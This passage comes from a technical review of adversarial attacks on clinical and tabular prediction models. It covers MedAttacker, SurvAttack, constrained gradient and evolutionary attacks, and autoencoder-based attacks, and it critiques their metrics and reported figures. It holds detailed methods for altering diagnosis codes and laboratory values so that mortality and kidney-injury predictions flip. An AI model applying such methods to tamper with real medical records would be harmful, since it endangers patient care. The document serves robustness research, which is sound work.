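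These rates are lower than the gradient-shortlist attack's 98% partly because Ye and colleagues divide by the whole test set, including patients the attack skipped because the model had already misclassified them. Their success rate therefore equals the drop in accuracy in percentage points. In the heart-failure test set of 1,848 patients, the attack flipped 426 of HiTANet's predictions, or 23%. If HiTANet had originally classified 80% of the patients correctly, the attack would have flipped 29% of those correct predictions.

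What the attacker is allowed to do probably matters more. MedAttacker could only replace a code with one of ten related codes, whereas the gradient-shortlist attack could add or delete any of 4,130 codes. Against HiTANet on heart failure, the success rate was 23.1% when the attacker could make five changes and reach 20 visits. It rose to 30.5% with 15 changes and the same 20 visits, and to 31.3% with five changes and 40 visits. Which visits an attacker can reach may matter as much as how many codes the attacker can change.

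The differences between models are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues recommend building health models on Transformers because SAnD lost fewer than 5% of its predictions on two datasets. But on kidney disease SAnD lost more than RETAIN, and HiTANet, the most vulnerable model on all three datasets, also contains a Transformer. The denominator also complicates the comparison, because a less accurate model has fewer correct predictions to lose. A model that labeled every patient healthy would be correct for about 75% of them, and no attack could flip any of those predictions.

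The full version of MedAttacker had a 23.1% success rate against HiTANet. When parts of it were removed one at a time, choosing substitutes at random instead of by testing caused the largest loss, lowering the rate to 18.0%. Choosing codes without first choosing a visit lowered it to 20.8%. Starting from equal odds instead of the contribution and saliency scores lowered it only to 22.2%, a difference of about 16 patients.

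### Can a black-box attack beat gradients?

Ye and colleagues also compared MedAttacker with LAVA, using RETAIN as the target. LAVA did better on heart failure (12.3% against 9.0%) and kidney disease (10.9% against 8.8%), as expected of an attack that uses the gradients. MedAttacker did better on dementia (14.7% against 11.4%).

The study suggests that the dementia dataset was too small for the model to learn its parameters well, which made LAVA's gradients inaccurate. This is doubtful, because the dementia data have only 15% fewer patients than the kidney data, and software calculates a trained model's gradients exactly, however few records it was trained on. The error more likely comes from using a gradient, which is a slope, to predict the effect of switching a code fully on or off. MedAttacker avoids this error because it tries each substitution and checks the result. The study doesn't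 state whether LAVA had to choose substitutes from the same category, so the two attacks may also have followed different rules.

### Attacking a ranking of patients

*SurvAttack* targets survival models, which predict how long a patient will go before some event. Here the event is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and a hospital could use the predictions to decide whom to treat first. The data cover 77,809 patients with five visits and about 66 diagnosis and drug codes each. For 84% of patients, the record ends before any injury. Statisticians call these patients censored because their time to injury is unknown but longer than the record.

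The usual measure is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order. Suppose three patients have kidney injuries after 1, 3 and 5 years, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 3 years. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the index is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. A patient whose record ends after 4 years without an injury is comparable with the patients injured at 1 and 3 years, but not with the one injured at 5.

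For each code in a record, SurvAttack tests what happens to the predicted time if it removes the code or adds a related one. It scores every option by this formula:

score = change in predicted time × e^(λ × similarity)

The similarity compares the altered record with the original, and λ sets its weight. SurvAttack then works down the list from the highest score. When it reaches a removal, it also tries replacing the code with a related code and keeps whichever change works better. It stops when the predicted time passes its target or the list runs out. It undoes any change that lowers the similarity below 0.90, and if that change was an addition or a replacement, the attack on that patient ends.

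SurvAttack plans its targets for the whole group of patients. It first shortens the predicted times of the censored patients, so that they look urgent. It then goes through the patients who did have an injury, from earliest to latest, and tries to give them longer predicted times than the censored patients, in the reverse of their true order.

| Concordance index | All patients, before | All patients, after | Injured patients only, before | Injured patients only, after |
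|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.084 | 0.549 | 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.550 | 0.413 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.059 | 0.624 | 0.060 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.069 | 0.653 | 0.064 |

On DeepSurv, the index fell from 0.693 to 0.057, a relative drop of 92%. The paper reports a 63.56% reduction, but that figure is the absolute drop of 63.65 points on a scale of 0 to 100, apparently with two digits swapped.

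An index near 0 mostly reflects SurvAttack's separation of two groups rather than a reversal of the whole ranking. The test set has 565 injured and 2,984 censored patients, which gives 159,330 pairs of injured patients and up to 1.7 million mixed pairs. Pushing the censored group below the injured group reverses all the mixed pairs, even if the order within each group stays the same. When the test included only injured patients, DeepSurv's index fell to 0.413 and CoxCC's to 0.455, not far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. N-MTLR and DeepHit still lost almost their entire ranking in that test. Their figures need some caution, though, because each model's index before the attack is exactly the same with and without censored patients, which is unlikely for such different sets of pairs.

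SurvAttack is a black-box attack, but it uses the true order in which patients will develop kidney injuries. It also alters the records of the entire group. The paper suggests that an attacker might get this order from early medical judgement or an earlier accurate analysis. At the reported 18 seconds per patient, attacking all 3,549 patients would take about 18 hours.

When attacks followed this plan, the method of choosing codes mattered less. An adapted version of PWWS lowered DeepSurv's index to 0.074, and SurvAttack without the similarity term in its score lowered it to 0.072. Random changes that did not follow the plan left the index at 0.564.

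### Does co-occurrence suit a replacement?

SurvAttack may introduce a new code only if it is a sibling of an existing one, meaning that both sit under the same heading in ICD-9 or in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification of drugs. The sibling must also appear in more than 75% of the records that contain the existing code. This second rule excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, or an open and a closed fracture of the same bone, which share a heading but shouldn't occur together.

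This rule makes sense for additions, because the altered record will contain both codes. A replacement removes one of them, so its plausibility depends on how often the new code appears without the old one. Suppose 1,000 patients have code A, 800 of them also have its sibling B, and another 20 have B alone. The share is 80%, so B passes. Adding B to a record that has only A moves the patient from a group of 200 to a group of 800, which makes the record more typical, but replacing A with B moves the patient to a group of 20, which makes it less typical. If 5,000 patients had B alone, the replacement would produce a common record, but the share would still be 80%.

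The filter also blocks some of the most believable replacements, such as a menu error that enters type 1 diabetes instead of type 2. The record then contains no contradictory pair, because the correct code is absent. If the aim is to keep the patient's condition the same, the swap is still a poor adversarial example, because it changes the diagnosis and the two diseases need different treatment. That is the reason to exclude it, regardless of how often the codes occur together, since codes that often occur together can also differ greatly in meaning.

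MedAttacker accepts any code from the same category without checking the rest of the record, which is why its published example contains conflicting alcohol codes.

In the SurvAttack paper's example, the attack replaced the drug code N05CA with N05CD, both of which are groups of sedatives. As evidence that this pair passes the filter, the paper cites the co-occurrence of C09DA and C09DX, but those are combination drugs for blood pressure, so their co-occurrence doesn't show whether the sedative pair passes.

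### Similarity according to a neural network

Earlier attacks on codes limited the number of changes. According to *SurvAttack*, this treats all codes alike, although deleting a cancer diagnosis changes a record far more than deleting a code for nausea. *SurvAttack* instead measures the similarity of two records with an encoder, a neural network that turns each whole record into a list of numbers. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

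The objection to counting is sound, but the encoder learned its representation by predicting survival, so training encouraged it to preserve only information that helps with that task. Two records with a high similarity may therefore look alike for predicting kidney injury while describing patients whom a doctor would treat differently. The attack will also tend to find any blind spots the encoder has, because it keeps only changes that alter the target model's output and barely affect the encoder's representation.

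A threshold of 0.90 has no fixed meaning either. If every record's list has the same large number in the same position, all the cosine similarities are high. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, even though their second numbers have opposite signs. Interpreting 0.90 requires knowing the typical similarity between two unrelated patients, which the paper doesn't report.

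In the paper's case study, SurvAttack removed two of the 44 codes in a patient's record, replaced four and added five. One of the codes it replaced was the only code at the first visit. The predicted time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, further from the true value of 6.86. The similarity was still 0.96 (printed as "0.96%"), above the minimum of 0.90.

The codes that SurvAttack added most often are stronger evidence that the score does not measure clinical similarity. A heart attack was the most common added diagnosis, present in 12.4% of attacks. Other acute ischaemic heart disease came second, and acute inflammation of the heart muscle was fifth. The paper cites research that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6 times. Most of the attacked patients were censored, and for them the attack tried to make the model predict an earlier injury. A model that predicts an earlier injury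 after a heart attack is added to the record is responding to a real risk factor, and few doctors would consider the patient's condition unchanged.

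## How can one attack change codes and measurements together?

An attacker who can alter both kinds of entry has to choose a set S of codes to switch and a list r of real-valued changes to the measurements:

maximise J( f(codes with S switched, measurements + r), y )

subject to cost(S, r) ≤ B, with the altered record obeying every rule

The best change to the measurements, r, depends on the set of codes switched, S, because deleting a code can change how strongly the model responds to a measurement. There are about 4 × 10¹⁷ ways to switch five codes in a single visit, too many to compute the best r for each. The attacker therefore needs a shortcut, as well as a way to count both kinds of change against a single budget, B.

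### Charging both kinds of change to one budget

An invented patient has the codes for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure (I11.0) and unspecified heart failure (I50.9). His lowest lactate of the day is 2.2 mmol/L and his highest is 2.8, or 0.22 and 0.28 after scaling. A hospital predicts death with this model:

z = −0.7 + 0.2 × I11.0 + 1.0 × I50.9 + 1.0 × lowest + 3.0 × highest

His z is 1.56, so the model flags him. Suppose he later dies. The attacker could lower both lactates to 1.5, delete both codes, or do both.

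| | Lactates only | Codes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| z after the attack | 1.10 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| L2 | 0.15 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| L0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gower's distance | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gower's distance averaged with share of entries changed | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Separate budgets: L1 of measurements, codes switched | 0.20, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.20, 2 |
| Invented cost | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Only the combined attack removes the flag. Under L2, a budget below 1 rules out any code change, but once the attacker has made the two deletions, the lactate changes add less than 0.01 to the distance. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues found that the attacks that barely touched the categorical columns altered 72–99% of the numerical features in the same two datasets. L0 has the opposite bias because it counts deleting a code and lowering lactate by 0.1 as one change each, although the deletion usually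 has much more effect on the model.

Gower's distance is the usual measure for mixed data. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) writes it as an average over all d features:

distance = (1/d) × ( sum of |change| / range for numbers + number of categories changed )

For this patient, Gower's distance equals the L1 norm divided by four, so changing one code still counts as much as moving a measurement across its whole range. Apart from this scaling, Gower's distance differs from L1 only for one-hot variables, where it counts a changed category once instead of twice. The same paper averages Gower's distance with the share of features changed, which makes deleting the codes count 1.8 times as much as lowering the lactates, instead of ten times as much.

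Separate budgets for codes and measurements remove the need to decide how much measurement change equals one code change, but they also prevent an attacker from using less of one budget to get more of the other. An attacker limited to two code changes can't delete a third code by leaving the lactate values alone.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure changes by the attacker's expenses instead of by distance. The costs of individual changes are added together, and increasing a value can cost more than decreasing it. In the table's invented example, falsifying a laboratory result costs 5 and deleting a code costs 1, so changing codes is cheaper. Real prices are sometimes available in fraud detection. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) puts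 the cost of changing an email address between $0.12 and infinity, the latter for addresses that are no longer available. Nobody has published a comparable price list for hospital records, so a researcher would have to estimate one.

A mixed distance can also be too generous. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a testing tool that combines a scaled Euclidean distance for numbers with a count of flipped columns for categories. An attack gets full credit for a record within this threshold:

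threshold = 2 × number of categorical features + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

Changing a category flips two one-hot columns, so an attack can change every categorical feature and still get full credit. The medians are also an odd choice, because a median doesn't measure how much values vary. Silva and colleagues tested the tool on network-intrusion data.

### Alternating between choosing and adjusting

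The attack in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) alternates between choosing features and adjusting them. Each round adds the feature with the largest gradient to a list, skipping any that an attacker couldn't change in real life, such as blood type. It then adjusts every feature on the list and moves each to a permitted value. To discourage odd combinations, the attack also penalises distance in an embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network produces from the record.

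One of their three datasets was clinical, with about 91,000 intensive-care patients and 126 features. The attack was not allowed to change 81 of those features. It flipped the predicted outcome for 94.4% of 500 patients, changing an average of 1.80 categorical and 1.64 numerical features. Only 21 of the 126 features were categorical, so the attack changed a given categorical feature about five times as often as a given numerical one. An attack measured by its number of changes would be expected to do this, because switching a category counts no more than slightly changing a number.

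That success rate applies to a neural network that Mathov and colleagues built for the purpose. When they tried the altered records on three tree-based models, 20–27% still worked. Choosing features by their importance to the tree model raised this to 36–61%. The final adjustment checks each feature separately, so a record with two contradictory entries can pass. The paper doesn't report run times.

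Kireev and colleagues use a simpler search, which repeatedly makes whichever single change moves the prediction furthest per unit of cost. It restricts continuous features to values on a preset grid. On card-payment data, where the attacker could change three features, the search succeeded on 45% of transactions with a budget of $10 and 68% with no budget limit, averaged over three models. For one neural network, its attacks cost only 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones. The experiments covered payments, home loans and Twitter bots. They treated the changeable features as independent, but laboratory values often aren't.

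### Turning codes into probabilities

*Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes M-Attack, a white-box attack that adjusts both kinds of input at once. It replaces each categorical feature with a set of probabilities. For the invented patient, the probability that I50.9 is present starts at 1. If the attack lowers it to 0.6, each record drawn from these probabilities either contains the code or doesn't, with a 60% chance that it does.

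One round has four steps:

1. Move the measurements along the gradient.
2. Move the probabilities along the gradient.
3. Return the measurements to their L1 budget.
4. Return the probabilities to valid values.

After the last round, the attack draws multiple records and keeps the most effective one. A random draw has no slope, so step 2 uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used this idea to attack discrete data.

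The limit on changed categories also needs a smooth substitute. M-Attack adds up −ln(probability of keeping the original value) over the categorical features, and penalises the total when it exceeds an allowance. This tracks the expected number of changes while the probabilities of change are small:

| Probability of keeping the code | Expected changes | M-Attack's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
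| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

An almost certain deletion therefore counts as more than four changes, which pushes the attack towards leaving several codes uncertain when deleting just one may be enough.

To keep altered records realistic, Xu and colleagues extend the Mahalanobis distance to mixed data by including the one-hot columns in the covariance matrix. That matrix has no inverse, so they keep only the m directions in which the data vary most. A change along a discarded direction adds nothing to the distance. This is a serious drawback for health records, because a strict linear relation between columns produces a direction with almost no variance. For example, if an attack broke the rule for the Glasgow Coma Scale total, part of that change would not count toward the distance.

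The experiments used data on card payments (108 numerical and 32 categorical features), home loans (73 and 28) and online advertising (13 and 7), but no clinical data. The attacked model was a small neural network in every case. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it flipped a correct prediction and an anomaly detector did not flag the altered record. On payments and advertising, M-Attack beat methods that changed the measurements first and the categories afterwards, while every method did well on home loans. The fastest competing method took less time, but M-Attack's run time didn't grow with the number of categories it could change. The paper shows the success rates and run times only in charts.

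An attack that changes measurements first can waste its budget. Suppose lactate affects a model's prediction only when the record contains a sepsis code. The attack would use its whole budget to lower lactate, then delete the sepsis code, so the lower lactate would no longer have any effect. M-Attack can avoid this because it changes codes and measurements together.

### One iteration of a constrained attack

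Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build the rules into the gradient. They convert each rule into a penalty that is 0 when the record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A ≤ B | max(0, A − B) |
| A = B | absolute value of A − B |
| Both of two rules hold | sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | smaller of their penalties |

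The last form can link a measurement to its missingness mask with the rule "the mask is 1 or the value equals the filler". Suppose lactate is missing and an attack raises its value from the filler, 0.10, to 0.13 but leaves the mask at 0. The penalty is 1 for the mask condition and 0.03 for the value condition, so the rule's penalty is 0.03, and its gradient pushes the value back to 0.10.

Their gradient attack, CAPGD, maximises the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties. The record of the patient with two codes and two lactate values must satisfy two rules. His lowest lactate can't exceed his highest, and I11.0 requires a second code for the type of heart failure, which in this small vocabulary can only be I50.9. Both rules have the form A ≤ B. To keep the arithmetic short, the example lowers z directly instead of raising the loss, and moves each entry by 0.05 times its slope.

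| Stage | I11.0 | I50.9 | Lowest lactate | Highest lactate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| After the gradient step | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| After rounding and projection | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| After switching both codes | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The original record satisfies both rules, so the penalties have no effect on the first step. That step breaks each rule by 0.04. Rounding restores the codes, and the nearest permitted lactate values are both 0.15. The model still flags the patient after these corrections. The last row requires a separate search that switches whole codes. Deleting I50.9 alone would break a rule and still leave z at 0.10.

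CAPGD handles rules such as "lowest ≤ highest" through penalties rather than projection, so the weight of a penalty matters. Suppose the attack continued from a lowest lactate of 0.17 and a highest of 0.13. The model's slopes would lower them at rates of 1 and 3, while the penalty would lower the lowest and raise the highest at a rate of 1. Both would fall at a rate of 2, and the violation would stay at 0.04. With twice the weight on the penalty, the next step would give 0.02 and 0.08, which obeys the rule. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) deals with this by giving each rule a multiplier and alternating between updating the altered record and updating the multipliers.

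For equations, CAPGD has a repair step, which calculates the right-hand side and writes the result into the feature on the left. The blood-gas formula would suit this, except that the rule language allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the formula contains a logarithm. A researcher could rewrite it in terms of hydrogen ions, the quantity that pH measures on a logarithmic scale:

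hydrogen ions (nmol/L) = 24 × PaCO2 / HCO3

When an attack raises PaCO2, the repair raises the hydrogen-ion value to match, and the software converts that value to pH before the model receives the record.

CAPGD also halves its step when progress stalls, keeps some momentum from the previous step, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

### Rules learned from the data

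Writing the rules by hand takes clinical expertise. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) instead extract them from a dataset, as combinations of values that should never occur together. Their attack first searches for a change that fools the model, while limiting both the number of features changed and the largest change relative to each feature's spread. It then uses a logic solver to look for a nearby record that obeys the rules. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), this second stage frees certain features so the solver can give them new values.

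Ben-Tov and colleagues keep a rule even if a few genuine records break it. In hospital data, their method would keep a rule against recording type 1 and type 2 diabetes together even if one patient had both codes by mistake, whereas a strict method would discard it. But like the co-occurrence tests, their method could also wrongly rule out breast cancer in men, so a clinician would still have to review the rules.

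### Evolutionary search, alone and combined with gradients

MOEVA, an earlier attack from the same research group as CAPGD, is an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. It selects for wrong predictions, small changes and few broken rules. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 100 generations of 100 new records each, or about 10,000 records per patient. Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records for which CAPGD failed to change the model's prediction.

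They tested the attacks on phishing websites, loans, computer-network traffic and one clinical dataset, WiDS. WiDS has 91,713 intensive-care records with 186 features and 30 linear rules, and is probably the same collection that Mathov and colleagues used. They attacked only the records of patients who died, aiming to make five neural networks predict survival. The table gives the percentage of these patients whose deaths the model still predicted, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. An altered record that broke a rule counted as a failed attack.

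| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD time (s) | MOEVA time (s) | CAA time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 3 | 65 | 49 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 3 | 52 | 49 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 2 | 48 | 41 |
| STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 3 | 64 | 59 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 5 | 77 | 25 |

CAA flipped 93% of TabNet's correct predictions but only 18% of STG's. On the clinical data, the gradient attack CAPGD beat the search attack MOEVA on all five models in less than a tenth of the time, although the paper presents gradient attacks as faster but less successful than search. The third attack in the comparison, a graph search based partly on the work of Kireev and colleagues, took 10,472 seconds on TabNet and left 73.1% of its predictions intact.

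We can probably learn little about codes from these results. Simonetto and colleagues set an L2 budget of 0.5, explaining that this norm suits both numerical and categorical features. If the categorical columns hold 0s and 1s, that budget is too small to switch any of them, so the attacks could change only the numerical features. They also tried larger budgets. Against TabTransformer, CAA left 45.9% of the deaths correctly predicted with a budget of 0.5, 22.6% with 1 and 2.6% with 5. A budget of 5 is large enough to switch 25 yes/no entries, but it also lets many measurements move across their whole range, and they don't separate the two effects.

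Evolutionary search can attack models without gradients, including the tree-based models that are still common for tabular data. On WiDS, it cut the share of deaths that XGBoost predicted correctly from 80.4% to 38.0%.

MOEVA also handles complicated rules better than CAPGD. On the network-traffic data, which have 360 rules, CAPGD flipped no predictions of any model, while MOEVA flipped every correct prediction that TabNet made. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only one rule, which equates two sums and involves 90 features, CAPGD still failed, while CAA cut VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.8%. CAPGD repairs an equation only when the left side is a single feature, so it couldn't repair this one as written.

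A hospital that tested its model only with gradient-based attacks could therefore think the model was safe when the attacks had failed because the rules were awkward for gradients to handle. Ben-Tov and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study, which concluded that rules make models more robust after its attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time. Their own attack succeeded 87.6% of the time with the same method of learning rules.

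### Editing a compressed version of the record

He and colleagues handle codes and measurements together by using a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the record from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the latent codes close to a bell curve, so that small changes to a latent code should produce realistic records.

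The attack encodes the record, adds a change δ to the latent code, decodes the result and gives it to the target model. For up to 300 steps, it uses gradients to reduce:

λ × lead of the correct prediction + ‖δ‖₂²

The decoder gives each category a probability, and the finished record contains the most likely one. One small δ can therefore change a category and several numbers together, in a combination that resembles the training data.

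He and colleagues score attacks by their in-distribution success rate:

in-distribution success rate = success rate × (1 − share of altered records that are outliers)

On census data, the attack fooled a standard neural network on 51.0% of records, and 16.5% of the altered records were outliers. Excluding outliers, the success rate is 0.51 × 0.835, or 42.6%. The table compares this rate with that of FGSM on the same type of network.

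| Dataset | FGSM success (%) | FGSM in-distribution (%) | Autoencoder success (%) | Autoencoder in-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 95.8 | 20.8 | 51.0 | 42.6 |
| Phishing websites | 94.6 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 80.6 |
| German credit | 98.7 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Electricity prices | 59.6 | 59.6 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 77.0 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 |
| Forest cover | 92.4 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 56.7 |

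The paper uses no clinical data and gives no run times. It also tested a soft decision tree and a TabTransformer, with broadly similar results. The attack did badly on the German credit data for all three models. That dataset has only 1,000 records, too few to train a good autoencoder. PGD reached an in-distribution rate of 70.4% on the same network.

The new measure multiplies the overall success rate by the overall share of attacks that are not outliers, which gives the right answer only if successful and failed attacks are equally likely to be outliers. If 50 of 100 attacks succeed and all 20 outliers are among them, 30% of attacks are both successful and realistic, but the formula gives 40%. The test for outliers also favours the autoencoder attacks, because it measures distance in the autoencoder's own latent space. As printed, the test compares the distance with a cut-off meant for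 the squared distance. With 16 latent numbers, that cut-off is 26.3, when it should be 5.1. If the software does the same, the test misses many outliers.

The decoder also introduces errors even when there is no attack. On the German credit data, it rebuilt 74% of the categorical entries correctly, so it got about three of the 11 in a typical record wrong. Such errors would be harder to notice with diagnosis codes. In RETAIN's format, with about three codes among 615 columns, a decoder that deleted every diagnosis would still get 99.5% of the entries right.

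The attack also changes many features, 4.66 of 12 on average in the census data. He and colleagues tried three ways of reducing this number, with little success. The attack probably altered all four numerical features in the census data nearly every time, because a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly.

### What a health record would have to specify

WiDS and the other tables have one row per case. A full health record also contains a sequence of visits, so a researcher would need to supply more information before using any of these attacks on it.

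| | M-Attack | CAPGD and CAA | Autoencoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Limits for each measurement, in addition to the L1 budget | Lower and upper bounds for each feature | Limits to apply after decoding |
| Formulas | A repair step, because the distance captures only linear relations | Equations with one feature alone on the left | Recalculation of derived values after decoding |
| Code exclusions | A check that rejects drawn records with forbidden pairs | Rules such as type 1 + type 2 ≤ 1 | A check on each decoded record |
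| Order of visits | Probabilities for each code at each visit, and a check across visits | Rules that link columns from different visits | An encoder and decoder that handle sequences |

M-Attack draws each categorical feature independently. If type 1 and type 2 diabetes each have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the drawn records contain both. CAPGD's rule language can express the exclusion directly, and can also handle order. A complication of surgery at visit 3 requires an operation by then, which becomes:

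complication at visit 3 ≤ operation at visit 1 + operation at visit 2 + operation at visit 3

A history of 20 visits needs 20 such rules for every pair of operation and complication. The total would soon exceed the 360 rules with which CAPGD failed on network traffic, so CAA would probably have to rely mostly on its evolutionary part.

The number of columns is a problem too. The heart-failure data of Ye and colleagues has 8,692 codes, so 20 visits need 173,840 columns even without measurements. Ye and colleagues instead store each visit as a list of codes, where adding a code fills an empty place and deleting a code empties its place. M-Attack could use the same format by treating each place as one categorical feature, but each feature would then have thousands of possible values, and Xu and colleagues left out every feature with more than 50.

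Rules that connect a code to a measurement are the hardest to obtain. The medical classifications and co-occurrence counts in *SurvAttack* could supply rules about which codes exclude each other, but neither covers laboratory values. CAPGD could express the link between type 2 diabetes and glucose as a rule that the diabetes code is absent, the patient takes metformin, or glucose is above a threshold. A clinician would still have to decide whether to add an exception for patients in remission or leave them out of the test.

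## How does the choice of encoding change what an attack can do?

An attacker alters a patient's record, which the model receives as columns of numbers. Whoever builds the model decides how to convert the record into those numbers, so the same alteration can change the model's input slightly under one encoding, substantially under another and not at all under a third.

### One variable in three encodings

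The 71-year-old's record includes a visit type, which can be clinic, emergency or planned admission. Ordinal coding gives each category a number in one column, such as 0 for clinic, 0.5 for emergency and 1 for planned admission. One-hot coding uses three columns. An embedding represents each category by a short list of numbers that a neural network learns during training. Categories with similar effects on the prediction tend to get similar lists. Suppose a network has learned (0.2, 0.1) for clinic, (0.3, 0.2) for planned admission and (0.9, 0.7) for emergency. The table gives the L2 size of each change.

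| Change | Ordinal | One-hot | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic to emergency | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Clinic to planned admission | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Emergency to planned admission | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.78 |

The ordinal distances come only from alphabetical order. With a budget of 0.5, an attack can change a clinic visit to an emergency but not to a planned admission. Swapping the last two categories in the list would reverse this. In their study of imperceptibility, He and colleagues avoided ordinal coding because an invented order distorts distances.

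Ordinal coding also lets small gradient steps change a category. If FGSM with ε = 0.3 raises a clinic visit from 0 to 0.3, the nearest category is emergency, so rounding turns the visit into an emergency. In one-hot columns, the same ε turns 1, 0, 0 into 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 at most, and rounding restores the clinic visit. But ordinal coding can also make a gradient attack miss a useful change. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the predicted risk, and a planned admission would lower it while an emergency would raise it. At the clinic visit, the predicted risk rises towards emergency, so a gradient attack doesn't move in that direction and never reaches planned admission.

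Some categories have an order. The movement score of the Glasgow Coma Scale, for example, runs from 6 (obeys commands) down to 1 (no movement). In one-hot columns, a drop from 6 to 5 is as large a change as a drop from 6 to 1. Ordinal coding, scaled from 0 to 1, would make these drops 0.2 and 1.

Embedding distances are harder to interpret. A planned admission may be close to a clinic visit only because the network treats both as low-risk. An attacker also can't type an embedding into a hospital record, so the attack has to end at one of the three learned lists. The gradient can still help to choose between them. If the slope of the risk score is 1.0 for the first number and 0.5 for the second, changing clinic to emergency should raise the score by about 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.0, and changing it to planned admission by about 0.15. These estimates can be wrong because a slope describes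 the effect of small changes, and switching categories may be a large one. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), a study of tampering with training data, replaces every category with a single real number instead of a list, so that one gradient method can work on all the features.

Published attacks use a mix of these encodings. Of six earlier papers that He and colleagues list in *TabAttackBench*, two used one-hot columns, one used ordinal numbers, one dropped the categories, and two converted the continuous features into categories. L2 distances from different papers can be compared only if the encodings match.

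### Counting columns instead of variables

*TabAttackBench* tests five attacks and random noise on logistic regression and three kinds of neural network. Three of its 11 datasets contain categories, which one-hot coding expands:

| Dataset | Numerical features | Categorical variables | One-hot columns | Most columns a valid attack can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 6 | 8 | 99 | 16 (16%) |
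| Compas (criminal justice) | 8 | 8 | 50 | 16 (32%) |
| Electricity prices | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 (29%) |

An attack that replaces all eight categories in an Adult record changes two columns for each, or 16 of the 99.

Against logistic regression, though, FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method changed 40–52% of the categorical columns in all three datasets. That is above the maximum for valid records, so many of the altered rows can't have described any category. FGSM would produce about this percentage without making a single valid replacement, because every column in a logistic regression has a slope. It raises roughly half of the 0s to 0.3 and would move the other half below 0, but the software resets those to 0.

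FGSM left the categorical columns almost unchanged when it attacked the neural networks. A likely explanation is that no gradient reached those columns, which would happen, for example, if the software converted the one-hot columns back into category numbers before looking up their embeddings. He and colleagues instead attribute the result to an algorithmic preference for continuous features, but FGSM has no such preference, since it moves every column with a nonzero gradient by the same amount.

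A near-zero percentage of changed columns can also represent many changes. In the earlier study by He and colleagues, which coded the census data in 98 one-hot columns, DeepFool made 2,089 changes to race, sex or marital status across 6,513 records. That is an average of 0.32 changes per record, which alter 0.64 columns, or 0.65% of the total. The problem is worse with diagnosis codes. Flipping five of the 8,692 codes in Ye and colleagues' heart-failure data changes 0.06% of one visit's columns, although the average visit has only about four codes. Counting changed variables or codes instead of columns avoids this problem.

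### Mixed and numerical datasets

In *TabAttackBench*, the mixed datasets were not consistently harder to attack than the eight purely numerical ones, a difference we would expect if one-hot coding made attacks harder. On Adult and Compas, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack did clearly worse than FGSM and related attacks. But on Electricity, which is also mixed, nearly every attack succeeded, and even Carlini-Wagner had a success rate close to 100% against three of the four models.

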